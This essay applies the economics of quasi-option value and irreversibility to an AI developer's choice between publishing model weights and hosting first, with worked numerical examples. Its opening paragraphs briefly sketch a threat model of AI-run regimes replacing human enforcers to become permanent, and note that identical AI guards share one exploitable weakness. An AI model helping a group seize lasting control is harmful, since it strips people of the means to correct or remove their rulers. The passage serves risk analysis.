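The destruction of a political order has often been permanent. Rome destroyed Carthage in 146 BC, and Spain and its allies conquered the Aztec capital in 1521. Both conquerors' empires later fell, but nobody has restored either state.

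Every past regime depended on people to enforce its rule, and none controlled the whole world. Those two weaknesses explain much of why rulers fell, since soldiers could change sides and neighbours could invade. AI might remove the first weakness by replacing the soldiers, and the second if one group gained a large enough lead over everyone else. In that case, history would be a poor guide, because past regimes had both weaknesses.

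A regime run by AI would not necessarily be stable, because it would have its own weaknesses. If every guard and official is a copy of one model, a trick that fools one of them will probably fool the rest, and the regime's opponents would need to find it only once.

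## Quasi-option value and how to calculate it

A published model, a leaked secret, a death and an entrenched regime are hard to compare, but each leaves people unable to act on something they learn later. In 1974, economists studying land and roads found a way to calculate the value of being able to act on later information.

### A wilderness and a ring road

Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) considers an official who must decide how much of a wild area to develop now and how much to leave for later. She can't undo development, and she doesn't yet know how much the wild land is worth, though she will know more by the later decision. She can use what she learns only if she preserves the land now, since she can still develop it later.

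Cost-benefit studies usually replaced each uncertain benefit with its average and compared the totals. Fisher (1997) later wrote in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that generations of analysts, himself included, had done this. Arrow and Fisher showed that this method undervalues preservation, because an official who preserves the land can still respond to what is learned later. They called the omitted value quasi-option value, to distinguish it from an older idea called option value.

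In the same year, the French economist Claude Henry (1974) studied a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are not risk-averse.

Arrow and Fisher wrote that "the effect of irreversibility is to reduce the benefits" of an action (quoted in Fisher and Hanemann 1985, *Quasi-Option Value*). An official then weighs the reduced benefits against the costs as usual. Arrow and Fisher did not conclude that officials should never take irreversible steps.

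### Hanemann's formula

Michael Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, defined quasi-option value precisely and worked out how it relates to the value of information. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, applied the same approach to a two-period choice between developing a piece of land and preserving it. The symbols below are slightly simplified.

- B₁(0) is the benefit in period one if the land is still wild, and B₁(1) is the benefit if the official has developed it.
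- θ (the Greek letter theta) stands for the fact that nobody knows yet, such as whether the forest contains a valuable plant.
- B₂(0, θ) and B₂(1, θ) are the benefits in period two from wild and developed land, which depend on θ. Both are in present-day values.
- E[ ] means the expected value, which is the average over everything θ could be, weighted by probability.
- max{ } means the larger of the amounts inside the brackets.

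An official who develops the land at once can expect

V(develop now) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

If she preserves it at first, and has to make her second decision without learning θ, she can expect

V(preserve, no news) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

If she preserves it at first and learns θ before her second decision, she can expect

V(preserve, news) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

Quasi-option value is the difference that the news makes to someone who has preserved the land:

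Quasi-option value = V(preserve, news) − V(preserve, no news)

The last two values contain the same terms in a different order. Without news, the official averages the results of each choice and then picks the choice with the better average. With news, she picks the better choice in each situation, and the results of those choices are then averaged. The value with news can't be lower, because she could always ignore the news and choose as she would have without it. Quasi-option value is therefore never negative.

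The formula assumes a risk-neutral official, who values a sure gain of 5 as much as an even chance of 10 or nothing, so it does not require any dislike of risk. Fisher and Hanemann also assumed that the news comes from separate research, such as a survey of the plants, and would arrive whether or not the official developed the land.

### Publishing or hosting a model

Suppose a developer has finished a model and, in each of two periods, can either publish its weights or offer hosted access. The model has a 90% chance of being harmless, in which case open weights bring society a benefit of 10 per period. If it is harmful, they bring a loss of 30 per period. Hosted access brings a benefit of 5 per period either way, because the provider can stop misuse but fewer people can use the model as they like. Before period two, testers will find out whether the model is harmful. Weights published in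 period one stay public in period two. The numbers are invented and could stand for millions of dollars, and a benefit in period two counts as much as one in period one.

Publishing now is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−30) = 6 per period, or 12 in total.

If the developer hosts the model first and has to make the second decision without news, period one brings 5. In period two, publishing is worth 6 on average and hosting is worth 5, so the developer publishes. The total is 5 + 6 = 11.

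If the developer hosts first and waits for the news before deciding whether to publish, period one again brings 5. In period two, the developer publishes the model if it is harmless, which brings 10, and keeps hosting it if it is harmful, which brings 5. The expected total is 5 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 14.5.

Quasi-option value is 14.5 − 11 = 3.5. The net gain from hosting first, compared with publishing now, is 14.5 − 12 = 2.5.

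A developer who ignores the information that will arrive before the second decision will compare 12 with 11 and publish, losing 2.5 on average. This can happen even if all the developer's estimates of the model's benefits and dangers are correct.

| Plan | Total if harmless (90%) | Total if harmful (10%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 20 | −60 | 12 |
| Host first, then publish without news | 15 | −25 | 11 |
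| Host first, then decide on the news | 15 | 10 | 14.5 |
| Host in both periods | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Hosting first will usually look unnecessary afterwards, because nine times out of ten the model turns out to be harmless and the developer has given up 5 for nothing. In the remaining case the developer ends with 10 instead of −60, a gain of 70. The average gain is 0.1 × 70 − 0.9 × 5, or 2.5 again. The fact that the feared harm didn't happen therefore doesn't show that hosting first was a mistake.

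Information is valuable only when it changes what someone does. Without it, the developer would publish in period two. Learning that the model is harmless would not change that plan, but learning that it is harmful would lead the developer to change course and gain 5 instead of losing 30. That improvement of 35 has a 10% chance of happening, so the expected value of the information is 3.5.

The example also depends on the weights being impossible to recall. If the developer could recall them, the best plan would be to publish at once, collect an expected 6, and withdraw the model if the tests went badly. That plan would be worth 6 + 9.5 = 15.5, more than any plan in the table. Without recall, publishing now is worth only 12. The difference of 3.5 equals the quasi-option value because both measure what the developer gains by being able to respond to the test results in period two.

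Tests of real models sometimes give the wrong answer, and a rival may publish a similar model while the developer waits. Either would reduce the gain from hosting first.

### How the answer changes with the numbers

The next table repeats the calculation for different chances that the model is harmful.

| Chance of harm | Publish now | Host first, no news | Host first, news | Quasi-option value | Net gain over publishing now |
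|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 | 13 | 14.75 | 1.75 | −1.25 |
| 8% | 13.6 | 11.8 | 14.6 | 2.8 | 1 |
| 10% | 12 | 11 | 14.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 4 | 10 | 14 | 4 | 10 |
| 50% | −20 | 10 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 32.5 |

With a 5% chance of harm, quasi-option value is still positive, but publishing now is better. Hosting in period one would give up 3 in benefits, and the news would recover only 1.75. The developer should publish immediately whenever the chance of harm is below one in 15, or about 6.7%. A positive quasi-option value is therefore not enough to justify waiting, which is the point of Arrow and Fisher's remark about reduced benefits.

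Quasi-option value is highest when the chance of harm is 12.5%, and it falls as the chance rises further. At 12.5%, a developer without news would find publishing and hosting equally good in period two, so news is most likely to change the decision. When the model is very probably harmful, the developer would keep hosting it anyway, and the tests would probably confirm that decision. At 50%, hosting first is much better than publishing, but most of the difference is unrelated to learning, because publishing a model with an even chance of doing serious harm is a bad idea even if no one will ever learn more about it.

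Quasi-option value also depends on the length of the two periods, and a short test before a long period of use can be worth a great deal. Suppose testing takes one year and the model is then used for five more, with the same yearly benefits and a 10% chance of harm. Publishing now would be worth 6 + 30 = 36, hosting first without news 5 + 30 = 35, and hosting first with news 5 + 47.5 = 52.5. Quasi-option value rises to 17.5, while hosting for a year without news still lowers the expected value by only 1.

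Discounting reduces the value of waiting. Economists often multiply later benefits by a discount factor, the value today of one unit of benefit next period. In *What's the Option?*, Traeger (2013) describes a project that costs 1 and will turn out to be worth either 4 or nothing, with equal chances. Starting now is worth 1 on average. Someone who waits to find out pays the cost only if the project is good, so waiting is worth 1.5 on average, but a period later. Waiting is therefore better only if the discount factor is above two-thirds. The threshold is much lower in the original model example, where the developer should host first unless benefits in period two count for less than about 29% of benefits in period one.

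### The bad news principle

Bernanke (1980) reached a similar result in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* while trying to explain why business investment rises and falls so sharply. He imagined an energy-importing country whose suppliers have just formed a cartel. Firms can buy machines that use a lot of energy or machines that save it, but can't convert one kind into the other. Since nobody knows whether the cartel will last, many firms wait to find out before buying either, even though both kinds seem better than leaving the money idle.

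Bernanke's rule is to make an irreversible investment only if the loss from delay is greater than the chance that the investment is a mistake multiplied by the loss if it is. In the model example, hosting for one period loses 1, since publishing would have brought 6 and hosting brings 5. The chance of bad news is 0.1 and a mistake would mean a loss of 35, so the expected loss from a mistake is 3.5. This is greater than 1, so the developer should wait.

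The size of the possible good news does not appear in this rule. Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, explains that an investor who commits now and one who waits for good news both collect the profits that follow it, so those profits are no reason to prefer either plan. For a given return today, the willingness to commit depends only on how bad the bad news could be.

To see the principle at work, suppose a harmless model would be worth 100 in period two instead of 10. Publishing now would then be worth 6 + 90 − 3 = 93, and hosting first would be worth 5 + 90 + 0.5 = 95.5. Hosting first is still better by 2.5, even though both totals are many times larger. If a harmful model would instead cause a loss of 50 in period two, and nothing else changed, the advantage of hosting first would rise to 4.5.

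This weakens one common argument for publishing early. A developer who says that open models will transform science in ten years has not given a reason to publish this year, because hosting first would preserve nearly all of that expected benefit. The benefit users would get during the wait is a good reason to publish now. If a harmless model were worth 13 in both periods, hosting in period one would give up 3.7 instead of 1, and publishing now would be slightly better (17.4 against 17.2). The principle also assumes that the later benefits survive the wait. If a year's delay permanently reduced them, that loss would also count against waiting.

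Bernanke's product of chance and size can differ from quasi-option value, and Hanemann noted that the two concepts are distinct. With a 20% chance of harm, Bernanke's product is 0.2 × 35 = 7, but quasi-option value is 0.8 × 5 = 4. A developer without news would keep hosting in period two, so only good news, which has an 80% chance and brings an extra 5, would change the plan. The decision whether to publish now depends on the bad news. Quasi-option value can come from either kind of news, depending on what the developer would have done without it.

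### Real option value

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a related measure for business investment, real option value, in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. It is the difference in value between a firm's best plan when it can postpone a decision and its best plan when it must decide now or never. In the model example, the best plan when the developer can postpone is worth 14.5. If the developer had to choose now between publishing and hosting for good, the best choice would be publishing, worth 12, so real option value is 2.5.

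Fisher argued in 1997 that this measure and quasi-option value were formally equivalent. Mensink and Requate (2005) disagreed in *The Dixit–Pindyck and the Arrow–Fisher–Hanemann–Henry option values are not equivalent*. They split real option value into quasi-option value and what they called pure postponement value, the effect of delay when no new information will arrive. Here, pure postponement value is 11 − 12 = −1, because hosting for a period brings less than publishing. Adding it to the quasi-option value of 3.5 gives a real option value of 2.5.

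The two measures are sometimes equal. *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?* (Aslaksen and Synnestvedt, 2004) showed that this depends on what the decision-maker would do in period one if no news were coming. With a 20% chance of harm, the developer would host even without the prospect of news. The best now-or-never choice is then hosting for good, worth 10, and both measures are 14 − 10 = 4.

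Postponing can be valuable even when nobody expects to learn anything. Suppose everyone knows that software owners need one period to repair their systems, and that publishing the model during that period would bring no net benefit in it. All the other numbers are as before. Publishing now would be worth 6, hosting permanently would be worth 10, and hosting for one period before publishing would be worth 11 even without news. Real option value would be 14.5 − 10 = 4.5. Quasi-option value would still be 3.5, and the other 1 would come from the delay itself.

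Traeger points out that real option value is easier to use as a decision rule, because a positive value always means postponing is better. Quasi-option value measures how much of the value of waiting comes from learning. That matters to a regulator because a delay whose value comes from learning is worthwhile only if somebody runs the tests.

### Value of information, risk aversion and loss aversion

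Quasi-option value is the value of information to someone who has already kept the choice open. Fisher and Hanemann showed that it is never smaller than the ordinary value of information, which is the difference in value between the best plan with news and the best plan without it. In the example, a developer without news would publish now and get 12, while the best plan with news is worth 14.5, so the ordinary value of information is 14.5 − 12 = 2.5.

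The difference affects how much to pay for a test. The test is worth at most 2.5 to this developer. If it cost 3, hosting first and paying for the test would be worth 11.5, which is less than the 12 from publishing now. A developer who compared the price with the quasi-option value of 3.5 would buy the test by mistake. With a 5% chance of harm, the test would be worth nothing, since the developer should publish now even if it were free.

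The older concept of option value does depend on attitudes to risk. Burton Weisbrod introduced it in 1964 as an extra amount that people might pay to keep something available when they aren't sure they will want it. Suppose a woman has an even chance of wanting to visit a park next year, and the visit would be worth $20 to her. Her expected benefit is $10, so if she would pay $12 now to guarantee access, the extra $2 is option value. *Quasi-Option Value* (Graham-Tomasi, 1993) reports that later research traced this extra amount to risk aversion, which Arrow and Fisher's result doesn't require. Weisbrod's option value can also be negative, because some people would pay less than their expected benefit.

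Loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size, can also lead a developer to host a model, even when waiting would teach nothing. A developer who counted every loss double would value publishing at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3 per period, and would prefer hosting at 5. That developer would host even if no tests were coming, and would host in period one even if the weights could be recalled. The risk-neutral developer in the example would publish now in either case. So when someone dismisses a pause as timidity, it is fair to ask whether the pause would still make sense if nobody were going to learn anything from it.

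### Counting it once

Quasi-option value corrects a calculation that leaves out future information. Adding it to a calculation that already accounts for that information would count it twice, as with the options lost in extinction. A developer who has worked out that hosting first is worth 14.5 has already included it.

Fisher and Hanemann described the correction as a "shadow tax" on development, an amount that the official subtracts from the value of development but nobody pays. In the example, the developer can start from the calculation without news and subtract 3.5 from the value of publishing now to get 8.5. Hosting is then better by 11 − 8.5 = 2.5. Comparing 14.5 directly with 12 gives the same answer. Doing both would count the correction twice and make the advantage look like 14.5 − 8.5 = 6.

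Counting quasi-option value twice can reverse the decision. With a 5% chance of harm, publishing now is worth 16, and hosting first with news is worth 14.75, which already includes the quasi-option value of 1.75. If a regulator added the 1.75 again, hosting would appear to be worth 16.5, and the regulator would delay a model that should be published now.

It is also possible to count too little. With an 8% chance of harm, publishing now is worth 3.6 more than hosting for good. But a developer who hosts now can still publish later, and that possibility is worth 1.8 even without news. Traeger calls this the simple option value. Adding the quasi-option value of 2.8 brings the total to 4.6, so the developer should host first. Comparing 3.6 with the quasi-option value alone would wrongly favor publishing, because it treats hosting as permanent.

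Some of the confusion comes from the names. The economist A. Myrick Freeman argued in 1984 that quasi-option value could be negative. According to Fisher and Hanemann, he had confused it with the net benefit of preserving, which in the model example is the difference between 3.5 and 2.5. They agreed with him that it is "not a magnitude which can be estimated separately" from the decision itself. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its manual on cost-benefit analysis, says that it is not a component of an asset's total economic value. But the chapter defines the term as the gain over the better of the two permanent choices, which in this example is 2.5. Readers comparing figures across studies therefore need to check which definition each study used.

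### Estimates from real cases

Fisher and Hanemann's 1989 paper includes a partly real example. Botanists had found a wild relative of maize in a remote part of the Sierra de Manantlán in Mexico. The plant grows back every year and is immune to several major virus diseases. Clearing the land before the discovery would have destroyed the chance to breed a new crop from the plant. Fisher and Hanemann assumed a 25% chance that preserving the area would bring any benefit from a new crop, with a maximum benefit of $6.82 billion. They put the expected future benefits at $3.111 billion for development and $0.763 billion for preservation.

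The quasi-option value came to $328 million, so developing the land at once was worthwhile only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount. An official who ignored the possibility of learning would have developed it for any immediate advantage. Fisher and Hanemann chose several of the figures for illustration, and admitted that they were "cheating" because the plant had already been found. The example shows how to do the calculation, but it is weak evidence about the size of quasi-option value in general.

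Few better estimates exist. The OECD chapter describes a 2002 study of tropical forests in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty justified preserving more forest, but that quasi-option value mattered much less to the decision than ordinary questions, such as how much the forests were worth to people in other countries. In a 2008 survey about water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa, Corrigan and colleagues estimated how much compensation people would need to give up a year in which to learn more. The amount was more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement on average, but the sample was only 158 people.

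The Costa Rican result is a warning for decisions about AI. In the model example, raising the chance of harm from 5% to 10% lowers the value of publishing from 16 to 12. That change is larger than the whole quasi-option value, and it reverses the decision. Developers rarely know the chance of harm that accurately. The calculation can show them that a pause for testing is worth considering, and roughly how low the chance of harm would have to be before they could skip it, but the result is only as reliable as their estimate of that chance.

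## When the prospect of learning justifies caution

In the example of publishing or hosting a model, hosting first was better because the developer could act on the test results. More generally, the prospect of learning more should lead people to choose more flexible options today. Economists call this the irreversibility effect, and the argument for it has four premises.

1. Nobody can undo the step.
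2. Information that could change the decision will arrive.
3. It will arrive even if nobody takes the step.
4. Somebody will be able and willing to act on it.

Waiting in order to learn makes sense only if all four premises are at least roughly true, though a developer can have other reasons to wait, such as giving defenders time to prepare.

### Whether the step is final

The premise that a step is irreversible can hold even if the step doesn't last forever, as long as living with a mistake, or repairing it, would be worse than the delay. Hardly any step is strictly final, since people adapt to most things. After a model is published, for example, software owners repair the flaws it can be used to find, and newer models make it obsolete. Where adaptation is fast, this is a strong objection to the premise.

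Another objection is that somebody else may take the step anyway. Suppose a rival is certain to publish an equally capable model at the start of period two, and that a second such model would add neither benefit nor harm. Only period one then matters, because period two turns out the same whatever the developer does. Publishing is worth 6 in period one and hosting 5, so the developer should publish. The premise therefore has to cover everyone who could take the step. But few developers can be certain what a rival will do, and a rival may be holding back a model until somebody else goes first.

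### Whether the news will come in time

Some research is too slow to help. Climate scientists may need another 20 to 50 years to learn much about some important aspects of warming. Tests can show within weeks whether an AI model finds security flaws, but no test of that length can show how a society changes after relying on AI for a decade. "More research is needed" is therefore a weak reason for delay unless its supporters can name a result that would change the decision and a date by which someone could have it.

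Slow learning does not justify carelessness in the meantime. *How Delayed Learning about Climate Uncertainty Impacts Decarbonization Investment Strategies* (Bauer, Mcisaac and Hallegatte, 2024) examines planners who learn only late in the century how much carbon the world can still emit. Their cheapest strategy was to invest more aggressively in cutting emissions, because abrupt changes to industry are expensive.

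The third premise fails if only wide use reveals the danger. This objection is stronger against delaying all use of a model than against delaying publication of its weights, because a provider of hosted access can watch millions of people use a model and still withdraw it. The provider can't observe what strangers would do with an unmonitored copy. It can learn some of this by giving the weights to a few testers under contract and asking them to remove the safeguards, though hired testers may be less inventive than criminals.

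### Whether anyone will act on it

Organisations often ignore bad news about a project they have already announced. By the time the results arrive, a company may have promised the model to customers and investors, and a regulator may lack the power to stop it. Z.ai's pause before it published GLM-5.3, for example, was due to end on a fixed date. It is easier to believe that a developer will act on what it learns when it commits beforehand to the result that would stop a release, and gives the decision to someone who doesn't profit from the release.

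The premise also fails in the other direction if no result would ever satisfy a regulator, because a temporary pause then becomes a permanent ban. In the example, hosting in both periods is worth 10, less than the 12 from publishing at once.

### How good the test has to be

The example assumed a perfect test. Suppose instead that the test catches a harmful model with probability *s* and never raises a false alarm. The developer hosts in period one, which brings 5, and publishes in period two unless the test has found a problem. A harmless model (90%) then brings 10. A harmful one (10%) brings 5 if the test catches it and −30 if it doesn't. The expected total is

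5 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × [5*s* − 30(1 − *s*)] = 11 + 3.5*s*

Publishing now is worth 12, so waiting is better only when *s* is greater than 1 ÷ 3.5, or about 0.29.

| Share of harmful models the test catches | Host first, then decide | Gain over publishing now |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11 | −1 |
| 29% | 12 | 0 |
| 50% | 12.75 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 13.8 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 14.5 | 2.5 |

Even a mediocre test can justify waiting, but a bad one is worse than no test because it delays the release and teaches the developer too little. If a developer's only test had a 36% chance of catching a harmful model, about as weak as Hong and colleagues' trial with novices, hosting the model first would be worth 12.26, barely more than publishing it immediately.

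The threshold depends on the chance of harm and on how long the model will be used. If the chance of harm were 8% instead of 10%, the test would have to catch about 64% of harmful models. If the chance stayed at 10% but the model would be used for five years after a one-year test, catching 6% would be enough, because each catch would prevent five years of harm.

False alarms reduce the value of waiting, because each one keeps a harmless model hosted and loses 5. If the test wrongly flags a harmless model with probability *f*, hosting first is worth 11 + 3.5*s* − 4.5*f*. If the test catches 80% of harmful models but also flags 40% of harmless ones, the total is back to exactly 12.

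The same arithmetic applies to the premises about timing and action. Let *a* be the chance that the results arrive in time and *w* the chance that somebody acts on a bad one. If the three chances are independent and there are no false alarms, hosting first is worth 11 + 3.5 × *a* × *s* × *w*. With each at 70%, the total is 12.2, slightly better than publishing. With each at 65%, it is 11.96, slightly worse. So a pause can be a mistake even when each premise is more likely true than false. A regulator can make a pause more worthwhile by improving any of the three, and the commitment to act may be the easiest to improve.

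### Epstein's condition

So far the developer has had only two choices, publishing or hosting. Many decisions come in degrees, such as how much of a forest to clear, and the irreversibility effect does not always hold for them. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) gives a condition under which it does. The paper compares two people who face the same uncertainty today, one of whom will receive better information before the next decision. Information counts as better if everybody who could use it would be at least as well off with it as with the alternative.

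Let *x* be the amount of flexibility someone keeps in period one, such as the number of hectares left wild. Let *p* be the chance of harm the person believes in after hearing the news, and let M(*x*, *p*) be the extra later value that one more unit of flexibility would then bring. The condition is that, for any two beliefs *p* and *q* and any weight *k* between 0 and 1,

*k* × M(*x*, *p*) + (1 − *k*) × M(*x*, *q*) ≥ M(*x*, *kp* + (1 − *k*)*q*)

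The left side is the average value of an extra unit of flexibility to someone who will find out which of the two beliefs to hold. The right side is its value to someone who must act on the average of the two beliefs. If the left side is always at least as large, better information never reduces the amount of flexibility worth keeping. If the left side is never larger, better information never increases that amount. If it is sometimes larger and sometimes smaller, the prospect of learning can raise or lower that amount.

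Publishing a model meets the condition. In period two, hosting is worth 5 and publishing is worth 10 − 40*p*, where *p* is the probability that the model is harmful. Having kept the weights private is therefore worth 40*p* − 5 if the developer prefers to keep hosting, and nothing otherwise. This value is 35 if the developer learns that the model is harmful and 0 if it learns that the model is harmless. The average is 0.1 × 35 = 3.5, the quasi-option value from the earlier calculation. Without news, the developer still puts the chance of harm at 10%, so it would publish and gain nothing from having waited.

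Epstein proved that, for any all-or-nothing step that fixes every later choice, the prospect of better information can turn a decision to commit into a decision to wait, but never the reverse. The prospect of learning also favors caution for a planner who can pave as much farmland as she likes but can never restore it, provided that people's welfare in each period depends only on the farms and roads that exist at the time.

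The prospect of learning may not justify caution for someone deciding how much to save. Spending is irreversible, so a saver who will soon learn which investments are good has a reason to keep more money in hand. But the same information will make her later investments pay better, so she can also afford to spend more now. Which effect is larger depends on her preferences.

### Warming and accumulated harm

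In the 1990s many economists assumed that the irreversibility effect supported faster cuts in greenhouse gases, because emissions are hard to take back and scientists would learn more about the damage. In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, Ulph and Ulph (1997) showed that even the simplest model of warming satisfies neither Epstein's condition nor its opposite, so his theorem can't settle the question. They found a different condition under which the effect holds. In the working-paper version, they also adapted an existing numerical model of warming and found that, for most of the values they tried, countries should cut emissions less now if they expect to learn more.

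The trouble is that the harm accumulates. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, point out that today's emissions directly affect people's later welfare, whereas in the older models today's decision mattered later only by limiting the available choices. Emissions cannot fall below zero, but this limit may hardly matter because governments would rarely want to cut that far. If governments can respond to bad news by cutting harder later, the prospect of such news gives them less reason to make sacrifices now that may prove unnecessary.

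### When learning makes repair cheap

A small example shows how learning can justify less care. Suppose publishing a model's weights would bring a benefit of 10, but only this year. There is an even chance that the model can exploit a flaw in widely used software, and if nobody finds a repair, the attacks will cause harm of 30. Without a repair, the expected value of publishing is 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −5, so the developer should keep the weights private.

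Now suppose researchers are sure to find the flaw before attackers use it, and the repair will cost 4. Publishing is worth 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 8, so the developer should publish. The danger is the same as before and nobody knows more today, but people now expect to learn how to fix the problem.

Here learning undermines the first premise because it creates a means of reversal that did not exist when the developer published. In the earlier example, people learned only whether they had made a mistake. Ingham, Ma and Ulph (2007), in *Climate change, mitigation and adaptation with uncertainty and learning*, similarly found that when society could adapt to warming as well as prevent it, irreversibility had a weaker effect and the prospect of learning was more likely to justify less action now. In the earlier numerical studies they reviewed, learning changed the best current policy only slightly, though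 this may reflect the models that economists chose.

Anyone who relies on later repair needs a good reason to expect it. If the researchers had only a chance *r* of finding the flaw in time, publishing would be worth 13*r* − 5, and the developer should publish only if *r* were above about 38%. Software owners have a long record of repairing flaws, but a death or an intercepted message can't be undone, so *r* is zero in those cases.

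### Prudence and risk aversion

Gollier and colleagues asked when the prospect of learning more about an accumulating harm should make people more careful now. They imagined people using, over two periods, a product that may be toxic, where the later damage depends on the total amount used. Scientists will learn more about the toxicity before the second period.

The prospect of better information has two opposing effects on how much people hold back today. They can use the product more sensibly later, so they expect to be better off and have less reason to hold back. But their later choices will also depend on what they learn, which makes their future more variable, and people who dislike this will hold back more as a precaution. The strength of the first effect depends on risk aversion, the preference for a gamble's average result over the gamble itself. The strength of the second depends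 on prudence, the tendency to save more when the future becomes less certain.

Gollier and colleagues proved that, if the risk is small or there are only two possible levels of damage, better information reduces early use when prudence is more than twice risk aversion, and increases it when prudence is less than twice. In symbols, if *v* is the satisfaction people get from consumption, the requirement is

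−*v*‴/*v*″ > 2 × (−*v*″/*v*′)

where the marks stand for the first, second and third derivatives. In a standard form of *v*, a single number γ (the Greek letter gamma) measures risk aversion relative to a person's level of consumption. At consumption *c*, prudence is (γ + 1)/*c* and risk aversion is γ/*c*, so the requirement becomes γ + 1 > 2γ, or γ < 1.

Statistical estimates of γ run from 0.1 to 100, so the theory does not settle whether learning should make people more careful. In a numerical example with γ at 0.5, improving the information from useless to moderately good cut the best early use from 10 units to 4. Adding a rule that nobody could remove the substance faster than it decayed cut the best early use further, to less than 2. With γ at 2, better information increased the best early use without the rule. With the rule, the two effects worked against each other, and a little more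 information could raise or lower the best early use.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argued that critics had made the effect look more fragile than it is. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the effect can hold even when one of them is not met. They also found that some apparent failures came from misjudging which choice was the flexible one. For example, a firm that orders machines before it knows the price of its product may keep more flexibility by ordering fewer if workers can easily replace machines, or by ordering more if they can't. The firm moves towards flexibility in both cases.

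They accepted that the effect fails for savers who care more about having a steady income than about the total over the years, but thought this was a special case and probably unimportant in practice. That seems too quick, because in the standard models a γ above 1 implies this preference, and many estimates are above 1. Under a simpler test in *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the effect holds if information becomes more valuable as people keep more flexibility.

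For AI, the case for waiting depends largely on the kind of decision. Publishing one model's weights is close to Epstein's all-or-nothing step, for which the case for waiting needs no assumption about prudence. Handing over one office after another to AI is more like emitting carbon, because each step adds to a total that affects people directly. For decisions of this second kind, Lange and Treich (2008) rightly warn in *Uncertainty, learning and ambiguity in economic models on climate policy* that neither uncertainty nor learning is a general argument for doing more or less today without a study of the costs and benefits over time.

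### Sunstein's two principles

A regulator can't work out gamma for every decision and needs a simpler rule. People tend to combine worries about irreversible harm with worries about catastrophic harm, but in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein proposed a precautionary principle for each.

Under the principle for irreversible harm, which uses his economic sense of "irreversible", regulators should buy an option to prevent the loss. How much they should pay depends on what they expect to learn, so all four premises apply. The harm need not be enormous. For example, a town might sensibly delay draining a small marsh until a botanist has examined it.

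Under the principle for catastrophic harm, regulators should give weight to the worst case. The mildest form requires them to take the expected loss seriously even when the disaster is very unlikely, because people tend to ignore remote dangers. It also requires them to count the disruption that follows when a great many people die at once. Under a stronger form, they should pay for a margin of safety, as a household pays more for fire insurance than it expects to claim. When nobody can put a probability on the disaster, Sunstein was willing to consider choosing the plan whose worst outcome is least bad, provided the cost is not too great.

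The two principles have different implications because only one depends on learning. If nothing more can be learned about a dangerous technology, there is no value in keeping options open, but a margin of safety may still be worthwhile. A country that delays publishing a virus recipe until experts have assessed it keeps its options open, while stockpiling vaccines reduces the damage whatever the experts conclude. Both principles apply to an AI system that might cause human extinction, so someone who rejects one argument for restricting it still has to answer the other.

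### Precaution in every direction

The broadest objection to precaution is that it forbids everything. Sunstein himself made this objection to the strong version of the precautionary principle, which requires governments to restrict any activity that might do serious harm until someone proves it safe. Restrictions can also do serious harm, so the principle, taken literally, forbids them too. A government that keeps a new drug off the market protects patients from its side effects but may leave others to die of the disease it treats. A government that closes nuclear plants may get more coal smoke.

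Sunstein thought the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They notice dangers that come easily to mind, and they mind losing what they have more than missing a gain. The dangers of a new AI model come easily to mind, but people can easily overlook an attack that a defender could have stopped with the same model.

Some official versions avoid the problem. The 1992 Rio Declaration, an international statement on the environment, says that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not delay cost-effective protection just because the science is unsettled. This leaves open how much to do, and "cost-effective" requires comparing protective measures with the alternatives.

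Sunstein proposed replacing the general principle with narrower ones that name the harm and weigh it against what is lost by preventing it. This works well for irreversible harm, because the value of keeping an option open is already weighed against what is lost by waiting. In the model example, a 5% chance of harm was too small to justify hosting first, so that principle doesn't forbid publication whenever harm is possible. His answer is less complete for catastrophic harm. If a system might cause a pandemic but might also prevent one, using it and banning it could both end in disaster, so regulators can't choose by looking at the worst case alone. They also have to ask how likely each disaster is, which may be unknown.

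### When nobody knows the odds

All the calculations so far have used probabilities. Economists speak of risk when people know the probabilities, as with dice, and of ambiguity when they don't. Uncertainty about climate damage is mostly ambiguity, according to the economists Heal and Millner, who reviewed ways of making decisions without reliable probabilities. Some of these methods use a range of estimates instead of one, and others use no probabilities at all. Estimates of the danger from a new AI model may be at least as uncertain, since there are few past cases to base them on.

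Suppose the test is again perfect, but experts' estimates of the chance that the model is harmful range from 2% to 20%, and nobody can say who is right.

| Plan | Value if the chance is 2% | Value if the chance is 20% | Worst possible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 18.4 | 4 | −60 |
| Host first, then decide | 14.9 | 14 | 10 |
| Host in both periods | 10 | 10 | 10 |

One rule is to judge each plan by the estimate least favourable to it. Hosting first then scores 14, hosting in both periods 10, and publishing 4. Another is to minimise regret, meaning the most a plan could fall short of the best plan for the same estimate. Hosting first falls short by at most 3.5, hosting in both periods by 8.4, and publishing by 10. Hosting first is therefore best under both rules. If the experts' range were 1% to 5%, publishing would be better at both ends and under both rules. Ambiguity therefore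 changes the decision only when the range includes the point where the best plan changes, which here is about 6.7%. Experts who can't agree on a number may still agree on whether it is above or below that point.

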